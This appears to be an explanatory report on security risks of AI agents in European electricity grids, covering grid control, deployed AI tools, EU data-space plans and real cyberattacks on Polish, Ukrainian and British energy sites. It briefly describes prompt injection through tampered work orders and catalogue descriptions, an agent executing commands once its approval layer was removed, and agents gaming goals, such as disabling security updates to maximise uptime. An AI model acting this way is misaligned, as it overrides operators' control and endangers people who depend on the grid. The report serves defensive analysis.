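# Security risks of AI agents that manage electricity grids and connected devices in Europe

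## How is a power grid controlled, and where would an AI agent fit in?

An electricity grid carries power from where it is generated to where people use it. High-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and local distribution networks deliver it to individual buildings. The companies that run these networks are called grid operators. A transmission system operator runs the high-voltage lines of a country or region, and a distribution system operator runs a local network. ACER (2026), the EU agency for energy regulators, lists 22 EU countries, from Portugal to Estonia, that share one alternating-current system.

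Computers already do much of the work of controlling the power grid. AI agents, which pursue tasks by calling software tools and may issue commands, could take over some of the decisions that people still make. An attacker who took control of such an agent might then be able to control physical equipment. The potential harm depends on where the agent sits among the existing controls and what it can do without anyone's approval.

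### Frequency, voltage and line ratings

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The grid's frequency shows whether the two match. Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and the large generators in power stations are heavy machines that rotate in step with it. *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) explains that when consumption exceeds generation, the missing energy comes from the machines' rotation. The machines slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus of generation has the opposite effect.

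*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485*, the EU's rulebook for running transmission networks, sets the standard frequency range in continental Europe at 50 Hz plus or minus 0.05 Hz. After the largest sudden imbalance the system is designed to withstand, frequency may deviate from 50 Hz by up to 0.8 Hz and should settle within 0.2 Hz of it.

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, varies across the grid, so operators have to correct it close to where a problem occurs. The normal range on 400 kilovolt lines in continental Europe is 360 to 420 kilovolts. To keep voltage within that range, operators adjust transformers or connect equipment that raises or lowers the local voltage. They can also ask for a different output from power stations and from inverters, the electronic devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

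A line's rating is the current it can carry without overheating. A hot conductor stretches and sags towards the ground, and enough heat damages it permanently. Because heating takes time, a line can usually carry a somewhat higher current for a limited period. Power divides among all paths according to their electrical properties, and when one line fails, its load shifts at once to neighbouring lines. Transmission system operators therefore follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the rest of the network to remain within its limits after the loss of any one element on a list of credible failures.

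### The layers of control

The fastest layer consists of protection relays, local devices that disconnect equipment without human approval when current, voltage or frequency leaves safe limits. Modern high-speed relays usually operate in less than 50 milliseconds, according to *On an Information and Control Architecture for Future Electric Energy Systems* (2022). The grid operator's engineers choose the relay settings in advance, and EU rules require transmission system operators to review their protection strategy at least every five years.

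Automatic reserves act over seconds and minutes. When a power station fails, the rotating machines elsewhere give up some energy simply by slowing down. Frequency containment reserves then stop the fall. These are generators, batteries and flexible loads that change their output or consumption in response to the frequency, and in continental Europe they must respond in full within 30 seconds if the deviation reaches 0.2 Hz. They leave the frequency steady but off target. To bring it back, the transmission system operator's central controller calls on frequency restoration reserves, using a quantity named the area control error:

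ACE = ΔP + K·Δf

Here ΔP is the difference between an area's actual and scheduled power exports, Δf is the frequency deviation, and K, in megawatts (MW) per hertz, measures how strongly the area responds to a deviation. The formula identifies the area where an imbalance began. If a power station in Poland fails, frequency drops across the whole grid and German generators automatically send extra power across the border. For Germany, ΔP is positive and K·Δf is negative, so the two terms roughly cancel. For Poland, both are negative, so Polish reserves have to make up the loss.

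Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019), an agreement among transmission system operators, describes automatic and manual restoration reserves, with slower replacement reserves as backup. Providers on the shared European platforms have 5 minutes to deliver automatic reserves and 12.5 minutes to deliver manual reserves, according to *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*.

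Control-room operators activate manual reserves and supervise the network through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements and sends commands to remote equipment such as circuit breakers. SCADA is part of operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that measure and operate physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Because the measurements are incomplete and noisy, other software estimates the condition of the whole network from them, which is called state estimation. At least every 15 minutes, each transmission system operator must simulate the failures on its list and check whether the network would survive them. If it would not, the control room prepares a remedial action, such as rerouting power or changing which generators run.

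Markets are slower still, working from a day or more ahead down to quarter-hours. Generators, suppliers and traders settle who will produce and consume electricity, and grid operators intervene where the result would overload the network. Aggregators also trade in these markets. They control many distributed energy resources together (small generators, batteries and controllable loads such as car chargers) and sell their combined flexibility. Their role can extend beyond the market layer, since one fleet of batteries can trade energy by the quarter-hour and also supply containment reserves that respond in seconds. The local distribution system operator may limit those reserves in advance if its network could not handle them.

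*A multilayer, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control* (2020) notes that automation dominates the fast layers of grid control, while slower control typically involves human decisions. An AI agent could plausibly fit into those slower decisions, in the control room, in operational planning or at an aggregator. A language model that needs seconds to answer cannot replace a relay that acts in 50 milliseconds. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC with German, Dutch and other partners, warns that AI may miss the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT).

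An AI agent that is too slow to act within the grid's fastest control layer could still affect what that layer does. Relays and inverters follow settings chosen in advance, so an agent with permission to change those settings could alter how the devices respond hours later.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent combines a model with the software that lets the model act. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the parts of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and a way of planning. It also lists privileges, the permissions that determine which systems the agent can reach and what it can do there. In a control room, the tools might include a power-flow simulator, a database of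 measurements and an interface to SCADA. The memory might hold the results of earlier steps or notes from previous shifts.

The agent works in a loop. It gathers information, takes an action, observes the outcome and decides what to do next. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what separates an agent from a fixed workflow, in which a programmer sets the order of steps in advance.

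A forecasting model has a much narrower role. It might use weather data and past output to estimate tomorrow's solar generation, and a person or another program then decides what to do with the estimate. A conventional optimiser chooses actions, but only by solving a problem that an engineer has fully specified. For a congested network, the problem might be to minimise cost subject to |fₖ| ≤ f̄ₖ for every line k, where fₖ is the flow on the line and f̄ₖ is its rating. If the data are right and a solution exists, the answer satisfies every limit in the problem.

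An LLM offers no such guarantee. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build some randomness into LLMs, so the same request can produce different answers. LLMs also accept instructions in ordinary language, which makes them useful for work involving alarms, manuals and operators' notes, but also gives attackers a way in that an optimiser that takes only numerical input does not have.

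Researchers often combine the two. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a conventional optimiser worked out which lines to open during preventive power cuts in wildfire weather, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate its decisions in a format that other software could check. The language model has a smaller role in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026), where an agent works on a network twin, a computer model of the Greek transmission grid. The language model picks the tools and fills in their inputs, and conventional solvers do all the calculation.

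### Three levels of authority

An agent may advise, propose commands for approval, or execute commands. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) finds a similar division in office automation, where a model can draft an email for someone to send, send it after approval, or send it on its own. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects several finer scales, but three levels are enough to show who can stop a wrong command.

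Suppose two parallel lines carry power towards a city and one of them fails. The other line is rated for 400 MW but now carries 460 MW, which it can withstand for 20 minutes. Meters at the substations measure the flow, SCADA sends the readings to the control room, state estimation confirms them, and an alarm appears. A control-room operator asks the agent to reduce the flow on the line.

The agent reads the network's condition and tests remedies in a simulator. It could adjust a transformer that steers power onto other routes, change how lines connect at a substation, or redispatch, which means lowering generation on one side of the bottleneck and raising it on the other. If the simulator shows that each 100 MW of redispatch takes 30 MW off the line, moving 250 MW would cut the flow by 75 MW, to 385 MW. The agent also has to check that no other line becomes overloaded and that the generators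 can change output in time.

An agent that only advises can recommend lowering plant A's output by 250 MW and raising plant B's by the same amount, but it cannot send either instruction. The control-room operator checks the suggestion with other tools, then issues the commands or does something else. GridOptions works this way, offering plans to manage congestion that operators can compare with their own. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes it as one of the first AI decision-support tools in a control room.

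An agent that proposes commands prepares them as machine-readable instructions that name the plant and its new output, and the software sends them once the operator confirms. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes this sequence for an agent trained by trial and error in simulation. When the agent predicts that a line will exceed its thermal limit, it searches for actions that would relieve the line. The operator reviews the candidates and confirms one, the system applies it, and both agent and operator receive the new state of the grid. Mylonas and colleagues tie each approval to a single-use token valid only for a particular user, session, tool and set of inputs, so approval to move 250 MW at plant A cannot authorise anything else.

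An agent that executes commands goes through the same steps but sends the redispatch itself. The operator learns of it from a log or a changed display. This can save minutes out of the 20, which is the main argument for it. If the command is wrong, the only remaining safeguards are any automatic checks between the agent and the equipment, and then the protection relays. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and they recommend limiting active AI control of OT without a human in the loop.

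An agent can move from one level of authority to another without any change to the model. The agent in the 2023 system was first trained for fully autonomous control and later placed inside an approval procedure. Mylonas and colleagues tested the reverse by removing the software layer that required approval. The same model then executed the action in all 45 runs that should have waited for an operator. An agent's authority therefore depends on its permissions and the surrounding software, and an attacker who can change those can turn an agent that only advises into one that acts.

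People can also give an agent more autonomy without meaning to. An operator who has approved hundreds of sound proposals may stop examining them, which leaves the agent with more autonomy than its configuration states. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this argument about automated finance. It suggests measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting faulty proposals, with execution blocked, to see whether anyone catches them. The same tests would suit a control room, where an operator with 20 minutes to act may do very little review before pressing confirm.

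### What counts as a compromised agent

A compromised agent is one whose instructions, data, software or credentials an attacker controls. Each could turn the overloaded line into a worse problem.

- Instructions: Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an agent to open a heavily loaded line in order to clear a diagnostic code. Planting text of this kind in material that an agent reads is called prompt injection.
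- Data: the attacker falsifies the flow measurements, and the agent relieves a line that was never overloaded while neglecting the one that is.
- Software: the attacker alters the model, its memory or one of its tools, for instance the simulator that reports which remedies are safe.
- Credentials: the attacker steals the digital keys with which the agent identifies itself and sends commands in its name. The model may play no part at all, and the logs would still show an authorised agent at work.

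An agent can also fail without being attacked. It may invent a measurement, misread a vague request or achieve its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. ASD's ACSC gives the hypothetical example of an agent that disables security updates because its task is to maximise uptime. A grid agent might similarly relieve an overloaded line by cutting off power to a city. Rafy also describes "action blindness", in which an agent issues a correctly formatted command without accounting for its physical consequences, such as splitting the network in two.

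An agent is compromised if an attacker controls what it does, for example by forging a sensor reading, and in error if it acts on a bad reading from a broken sensor. The resulting command may be identical, but the difference matters greatly for defence. Accidental errors have no reason to coincide with the hour when the grid is weakest, and engineers can estimate how often they occur by testing. An attacker can wait for that hour, send the same bad command through many agents at once, and study the checks beforehand to find one that the command will pass.

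## How far have AI agents and data spaces entered Europe's grids?

European grid operators already use AI widely, much of it for forecasting and maintenance. At least one, Swissgrid in Switzerland, also lets an AI tool issue commands, though the tool's published description mentions no language model. Vendors and research institutes have presented language-model assistants for European control rooms, but these only advise. Data spaces, through which organisations exchange data under common rules, are at an early stage. The INSIEME project is deploying the technology in 16 EU member states.

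### Systems in use and on trial

| System | Task | Language model? | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer Autopilot (Swissgrid) | Activates reserve power | None mentioned | Executes | In operation since the first half of 2025 |
| GridOptions (TenneT) | Suggests switching plans | No | Advises | First version in use |
| GridCompanion (Fraunhofer IOSB-AST) | Analyses faults and grid data | Yes | Advises | First trials in operational settings |
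| Enline's assistant | Runs grid studies and recommends actions | Yes | Advises | On offer, no customer named |
| PSS E (Siemens) | Automates network planning studies | Not stated | Planning only | Announced in May 2026 |

The table includes only systems that companies and institutes have publicised, and none of them belongs to an aggregator. Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected broader data from distribution system operators. ATA Insights' *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids* reports, citing the centre, that over 60% of these operators use AI in core grid operations. "Core grid operations" could include anything from demand forecasting to automatic switching, so the figure gives little indication of how much authority the AI has.

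Swissgrid's Optimizer Autopilot has the most authority of the five. It predicts how much reserve power the grid will soon need to correct imbalances, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval.

At first, the tool only advised operators. Steiner, in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, traces it to several master's theses. Control-room operators were sceptical of the tool and hardly used it, partly because it took up so much of their time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help raise its use, and between January and May 2025 a joint team put an automatic version into operation. Operators now check its results regularly. Swissgrid automated the decision partly because the advice was too laborious to use, and other busy control rooms may do the same.

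The Autopilot uses schedules, forecasts and prices, so there is no obvious way to attack it through prompt injection. However, falsified measurements or stolen credentials could make it activate the wrong amount of energy. It can activate only what providers have offered, which limits the harm. Steiner describes no other limit and does not explain what the tool does when its input data are wrong.

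*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* describes the first AI decision tools in transmission control rooms as still confined to assistance, with GridOptions at the Dutch operator TenneT as its example. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, present a first version for part of the 110 kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It looks for inexpensive ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing the layout of connections inside those substations. The tool treats a day as a sequence of layouts and searches for the sequence that minimises

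Σₜ Σₖ wₖ · cₖ(τₜ, τₜ₊₁)

Here τₜ is the layout at time t, cₖ is the penalty for the next step on criterion k, such as line loading or the amount of switching, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The tool repeats the search with many sets of weights and discards near-duplicates, which leaves 20 to 30 plans for a day. TenneT's usual simulation software checks these plans, and the control-room operator chooses one. Fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

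Computing new plans every day would have taken too long and given operators too much unfamiliar material to study. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist of plans, to be revised perhaps once a month after evaluation with the operators. The shortlist also happens to limit what an attacker could do by corrupting the forecasts. The attacker could make a bad plan look good, but only a plan that operators had seen before.

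Language models are starting to be used as assistants in control rooms. GridCompanion, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, helps with fault analysis, load-flow studies and documentation. According to VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026), it runs on the grid operator's own computers with models such as Mistral Small 4, and it can read from existing applications but not change anything in them. First trials are under way in operational grid environments. Local hosting keeps data on site and prevents attacks through a cloud connection, but it does not protect against misleading text in documents that the assistant reads.

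Enline, a software vendor, offers an assistant with a wider task. It watches live measurements for anomalies, and a language model selects which of the control room's analysis programs to run and in what order. The assistant then makes a recommendation, which the operator can accept or reject. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026), a case description from the electricity industry association, reports that operators accept 70 to 85% of recommendations and decide 40 to 65% faster. It names no utility and gives no method for these figures. Even if accurate, the figures do not show whether operators still examine the advice closely.

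Other products are further from live control. Spencer Jones (2026) reports in *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* that a European consortium has released AINETUS, open-source software that shows control-room operators the state of the grid alongside AI recommendations. Siemens has added what it describes as agentic features to PSS E, its software for planning transmission networks. Engineers usually have more time to catch an error in a planning study than in a switching command.

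PSS E now runs on Gridscale X, a platform on which different programs share one model of the grid. The Dutch distribution operator Alliander has moved 85 applications onto the platform, according to BDC Magazine's *Siemens’ Gridscale X redefines system operations and agentic transmission planning* (2026). The announcement does not describe any agent controlling Alliander's network. But a shared platform makes it easier to connect an agent to many tools at once, so a badly configured agent could reach more of them.

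### Research prototypes

Researchers have built language-model agents that carry out longer chains of grid analysis in simulation. Mylonas and colleagues survey several of them and have built their own assistant, which works on a model of the Greek transmission network. GridMind links language-model agents to conventional solvers to find the cheapest generation pattern that respects the network's limits and to test what happens when a line or power station fails. It ran on standard benchmark networks. X-GridAgent splits the work into planning, coordination and execution, and ran on a synthetic model of the Texas grid. PowerChain assembles sequences of analyses for local distribution networks, and aLLarMa helps interpret alarms.

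Mylonas and colleagues compared seven earlier systems and found no publication that described a mandatory human approval step before execution. They note that a system may have safeguards that its publication doesn't mention. A missing approval step does little harm in a simulator, but a company that moved such a design into a control room would have to add one.

### What the European Commission plans

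The European Commission wants to speed up this development. Its *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026), published on 3 June, proposes AI foundation models for managing and planning grids. A foundation model learns from large and varied datasets, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. The Commission expects these models to improve forecasting, congestion management, fault detection and investment planning. It plans to develop and test proof-of-concept models in the first quarter of 2027 and have the first operational models by the end of the year.

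The Commission puts support for AI technologies in energy under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, at around €75 million over 2026 and 2027. Dedicated calls offer €30 million in the first year and €20 million in the second. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* lists one call on data sharing for training foundation models and another that would fund large-scale validation of AI tools in operation, including generative ones. The Commission's interest extends beyond office analysis, since the study behind the Roadmap lists real-time control optimisation and the activation of flexible demand among its main uses for AI.

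The AI.grids project is meant to build the grid models. Its 48 founding partners include 12 transmission operators, six distribution operators and 21 research bodies, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). CRESYM, a European research association, coordinates it. According to Fraunhofer's *AI.Grids*, the partners have chosen ten first uses in two groups. One group covers static models of the network, for example to calculate power flows, and the other covers forecasts of generation and demand.

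The project's timetable is not entirely clear. Monti, a Fraunhofer researcher who proposed AI.grids with two colleagues, expects the first operational software in early 2027, but the Commission's schedule includes only proof-of-concept models for that time. Monti and the Commission may mean different things by "operational".

The models can calculate power flows and forecast demand without authority to send commands. They could still affect commands indirectly, for instance if an agent used a fast power-flow model to test its proposed remedies. If many grid operators adopted the same model, they would share its faults, including any that an attacker had planted through the training data. The partners intend to publish the software as open source, which would let outsiders, including attackers, look for such faults.

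The Commission argues, partly on grounds of sovereignty, that a sector as strategic as energy should use AI that the EU develops and manages. This would reduce the risk that a foreign supplier withdraws or alters a model, but it would not by itself make the model harder to deceive.

The Commission plans a European AI energy safety transformation group, which would draw on experience from the car and aviation industries. The group would treat AI safety as a property of the whole energy system, support exchanges about incidents and monitor high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Shared incident records would be valuable because companies could learn from errors at others that use similar software. However, the Roadmap sets no start date for the group and gives it no power to inspect systems or demand reports. The Commission also plans test environments, supervised with member states, where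 developers can try out energy AI.

The last part of the plan concerns data. Companies already exchange energy data for billing, switching supplier and running the grid, but the rules and interfaces differ between countries. Reusing this data to train AI is harder because grid operators often hesitate to share detailed records. The Commission intends to assess a common framework for both purposes in 2026 and develop it from 2027.

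The European Commission took a first legal step on 17 July 2026 with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to the Florence School of Regulation, the proposal would oblige transmission and distribution operators to set up a framework for exchanging grid data, though sharing would be voluntary. ENTSO-E, for transmission operators, and the EU DSO Entity, for distribution operators, would coordinate the framework. According to the European Parliament's summary, the proposal also covers access, cybersecurity and the development of digital tools.

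### How a data space works

In a data space, participants usually keep their data on their own computers rather than in a central store. Each participant runs a connector, a program that communicates with the other participants' connectors. For example, an aggregator that wants to schedule the next day's car charging could use its connector to request a distribution operator's forecast of spare capacity on a local network.

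1. The aggregator proves its identity to an organisation that the participants trust and receives a signed digital credential. Its connector presents the credential to the grid operator's connector, which checks the signature.
2. The aggregator searches a catalogue and finds the forecast. The entry describes the data and the terms of use, while the forecast itself stays with the grid operator.
3. The two connectors agree on terms. The aggregator might have to use the forecast only for scheduling and delete it after 30 days. Both sides keep a record of the agreement.
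4. The grid operator's connector opens access, often for a limited time, and the forecast passes from one company to the other.

The planned Common European Energy Data Space would make exchanges of this kind possible across the EU. Member states decide how to manage energy data, and several have built their own platforms. The INSIEME project aims to link these platforms in a federation, according to E.DSO's *INSIEME*. It runs from April 2025 until 2028 and has 54 partners, including grid operators and flexibility service providers, according to Enlit's *How INSIEME is building the Common European Energy Data Space*. In the EU Energy Projects Podcast's *Episode 46*, an INSIEME representative describes deployment in 16 member states across seven categories of use, including energy efficiency and flexibility. Much of the technology comes from five earlier EU research projects.

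Grid operators in the 16 countries where the data space is deployed may not depend on it to run their networks. In November 2025, ENTSO-E (2025) was still urging Europe to move beyond pilots. It wants a digital system that supports near real-time data exchange and the safe use of AI, which would bring data spaces much closer to grid operation. AI.grids partners already plan to share data and models through connectors aligned with the common energy data space, according to Fraunhofer Center Digital Energy's *The AI.grids Initiative*.

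### What a data space adds to security and to risk

A well-run data space is more secure than emailing spreadsheets or sharing one password among several companies. The recipient can check who sent the data, and encryption and signatures protect it in transit. Each company can decide which participants may see each dataset, and records of past agreements help investigators trace who received what. An anonymous outsider would find it harder to mislead an agent that accepted data only through a connector.

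The connector cannot verify that the data are true. Suppose the local network in the example has 2 MW of spare capacity, but an attacker inside the grid operator's forecasting system changes the figure to 12 MW. The grid operator's connector sends the false forecast under a genuine credential, and it passes every check at the aggregator's end. The aggregator could then schedule 10 MW more charging than the network can carry. The same would happen with a faulty meter or with false data injection, in which an attacker alters measurements at their source. To catch the error, the aggregator would need independent evidence, such as its own measurements or the network's usual capacity at that hour.

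Someone who stole a participant's credentials could publish false data in its name and download whatever others had agreed to share with it, all without breaking into the forecasting system. The Commission intends to use European Business Wallets, digital identities for companies, to help participants identify themselves. A common identity is easier to verify and to cancel after a theft, but it is more valuable to steal if it opens many services. The damage depends on how quickly someone notices the theft and how much each credential allows. Separate credentials for reading and publishing would limit what a thief could do, and short periods of validity would limit how long the thief could do it.

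Connector software links a company's internal data to other companies, so a serious security flaw in it might let an outsider skip the access checks. Participants running the same version share its flaws until they install a fix. The energy data space may well use common software. *Simpl-Open & Common European Energy Data Space* (Gammarota, 2025) reports a feasibility study of Simpl-Open, shared data-space software that the EU is developing. Shared code can also improve security, because one team can examine it thoroughly and one fix can serve everyone. The risk depends largely on how fast participants install fixes and on whether the connector runs on a machine that can also reach operational technology.

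A data leak is harder to repair than a stolen credential, because a company can cancel the credential but cannot recall a network map that someone has copied. The agreed terms may forbid further use, but once the recipient has the data, the sender has to rely largely on the recipient's honesty and security. Detailed grid data would help an attacker find the lines with the least spare capacity and the hours when a failure would do the most harm. Household meter readings can reveal when people are at home.

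Training AI models gives companies reason to pool more data. AI.grids plans to create synthetic data where grid operators cannot share real records. That lowers the risk of a leak, though a model trained on artificial networks may miss features peculiar to real ones. Models trained on real records can also leak data, because they sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. The partners would need to test for this before publishing a model, since they could not withdraw copies that others had made.

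These risks are inferred from how data spaces work, not from reported attacks. There is even less evidence about AI agents that use a data space on a company's behalf. The Commission's Roadmap and Fraunhofer's accounts of AI.grids cover data sharing for energy services and model training, but neither describes an agent that searches a catalogue or accepts terms by itself. Such an agent would read descriptions written by other companies, so an attacker with a valid or stolen credential could plant instructions in them. The agent might also accept terms its owner would have refused, or give confidential data to a participant that made a convincing request. A company could reduce these risks by letting the agent search for offers while a person, or a program with fixed rules, approves the terms and decides which data to share.

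## What have attackers already done to European energy systems and connected devices?

Cyberattacks have cut off electricity in Ukraine, destroyed control equipment at Polish wind and solar farms, and stopped a turbine at a Polish power plant. One reportedly forced a small British generator offline for four days, and in autumn 2026 attackers warmed the fridges and freezers of hundreds of European shops. No published account of these attacks describes anyone taking over an AI agent that ran energy equipment. However, the attacks show how intruders reach the equipment that an agent would control and what they can do once they get there.

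### The outages in Ukraine

The Slovak security company ESET attributes power outages in Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016 to Sandworm, a group that investigators commonly link to Russian military intelligence. The 2015 attack left more than 230,000 people without power, according to ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026). The attackers targeted distribution control centres in 2015 and a transmission substation in 2016, according to *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos.

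Control centres and large substations attract attackers because one intruder can disconnect many customers from a single place. Sandworm's Industroyer malware can communicate with grid equipment in the industrial protocols that energy companies use. In April 2022, Ukrainian responders stopped an attempt to use a new version of it. Circuit breakers generally cannot distinguish a valid command sent by an operator from one sent by malware or an AI agent. An agent authorised to execute commands would therefore give attackers another place to send them from.

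### The attacks on Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, investigated. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers all of these attacks except the one on the smaller heat and power plant, which the team disclosed in August 2026.

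A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a substation that is usually unstaffed. A small computer there, the remote terminal unit, sends measurements to the distribution system operator and passes commands back. The attackers got in through remote-access devices that were exposed to the internet and required only a password. Many of the machines behind those devices still had default passwords.

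The attackers then loaded corrupted software onto many of the terminal units, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. They wiped some of the computers that show technicians the state of the site. They also gave communication devices new passwords and unreachable addresses, which slowed the repairs. Some of this looked automated, since the attackers worked through the devices in order of network address and gave up on a group of devices when one attempt failed.

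The farms kept generating power because the terminal units only carry information and commands. Without those units, the distribution system operators could not monitor or control the sites, according to an alert from the American agency CISA, reported by CyberScoop. Dragos, quoted in The Record, found that the attackers had disabled some key equipment "beyond repair".

Sources disagree on how close Poland came to a blackout. Its digital affairs minister said it came "very close", according to The Record. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* states that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but concludes that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid at that time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30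 Sites* puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of the country's output.

CERT Polska's account is more convincing because it rests on a detailed investigation, while the minister's remark came with no published analysis. The British figure may come from confusing heat with electricity. The larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and Euronews (2026) describes the danger as a loss of heating.

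If an AI agent had been managing the local networks, it would have lost contact with 30 sites on the same day. A well-designed agent would have treated their output as unknown, but one that assumed it was zero might have called up unneeded generation and caused an imbalance between supply and demand.

In two cases the attackers also deleted files that protection relays need to run, and the relays shut down. Relays therefore may not be a reliable last safeguard against a bad command from an agent, because an attacker who can reach both the agent and the relays could disable the relays first.

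### The two heat and power plants

At the larger plant, suspicious activity began in March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible throughout. Intruders stole credentials and were particularly interested in computers with "scada" in their names. On 29 December they spread DynoWiper, a program that destroys files, across the plant's office network. ESET found no code targeting industrial equipment in the samples.

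Antivirus software did not recognise the program. A second security tool halted the destruction on more than 100 machines when the program began to alter decoy files that the tool was monitoring. A modified version also failed the same day, but the attackers overwrote parts of some server disks by another method. The plant's heat supply continued. The second tool could stop a program nobody had seen before because it reacted to what the program did. A check on an AI agent could similarly be based on the effect of a command, regardless of who appears to have sent it.

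The attack on the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system at about 7 a.m. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, and the company assumed they had made a mistake. It reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska knew of the day's other attacks and investigated the stoppage as a possible attack.

The investigation took more than three months. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the route began at one of the wind farms:

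1. The attackers entered the wind farm's network and reached its mobile router.
2. The router belonged to a private mobile network that the distribution system operator used to communicate with its sites. The network allowed any connected device to contact any other.
3. One of those devices was a controller inside the heat and power plant, which still had its default password.
4. From that controller the attackers explored the plant's operational technology for a week. On 29 December they switched other controllers, which ran the turbine and the water treatment, to stop and locked them with a password.

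CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route, and its survey found that the same network configuration was common in Poland. The plant's owner had secured its firewall well enough to resist repeated login attempts, but the weak point was a network that someone else managed and everyone treated as private. An agent that accepts data or commands from a partner's network would face the same kind of risk.

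Staff at the plant reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. They started at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and restored the plant before any customer lost heat or electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs, and the attackers had damaged the device they used to get in. If an AI agent had been running the turbine, staff could easily have blamed the agent and stopped investigating. Logs stored on a separate machine would have helped staff tell an attack from a mistake.

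### Who attacked Poland?

Investigators attribute the attacks to Russia but disagree about which Russian service was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attacks largely matched those used in earlier campaigns by a group known as Static Tundra or Dragonfly. MITRE's *2025 Poland Wiper Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of cyberattacks, links that group to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB).

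ESET attributes DynoWiper to the Sandworm group with medium confidence because the program's structure and the way the attackers spread it resembled Sandworm's earlier operations. Dragos identifies the attackers, with moderate confidence, as Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska also noticed similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's tools but found them too general to support a conclusion.

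Both attributions could be right. ESET did not see how the attackers first got in, and it says another group may have gained access and handed it over to them. In July 2026 the EU, in its *Cyber / Russia* statement, and the UK both blamed the FSB's 16th Centre. Neither text gives technical evidence about who wrote the malware.

For grid operators, the choice of target may matter more than which service was responsible. Dragos calls this the first major coordinated attack on distributed energy resources at scale. Such sites are numerous, have tight budgets and depend on remote connections. Because they are configured similarly, an attacker can repeat one method at many of them. Many are also too small for stricter security rules to apply.

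### The British generator

A British case from July 2026 shows how little may become public when the target is small. Hackers linked to Iran shut down an electricity generator for four days, according to a Telegraph report summarised in Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*. Energy minister Michael Shanks confirmed a cyber incident but called the generator "tiny" and said nobody had lost power (Envirotec, 2026). The government has not attributed the attack to Iran or anyone else, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*.

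Officials have not named the site or explained how the attackers stopped it, so it is unclear whether AI played any part. A government source said the site was far below the size at which generators must notify the authorities of cyber incidents, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*. The Irish Times (2026) noted that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had apparently received no reports of outages from regulated power-station operators. Official counts of attacks on generators may therefore miss small sites like those the Polish attackers chose.

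### Supermarket fridges

The refrigeration attacks of autumn 2026 are the clearest European example of someone changing the settings of many connected devices at once, although they did not target the energy system. Commercial freezers are also controllable loads, the kind of device an aggregator might one day let an AI agent adjust.

The October wave began on the night of Sunday 11 October, mostly in France. Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks* gives estimates of about 350 to 700 affected shops. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack* reports that Intermarché counted 150 affected shops and Carrefour about 80, and that two supermarkets in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost a combined €270,000 worth of goods. Shops in Belgium and the Netherlands also had trouble. The Dutch group Ahold Delhaize reported a security problem in its company network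 at the same time, which Help Net Security's *Cyberattacks hit European grocers* (2026) treats as a separate attack.

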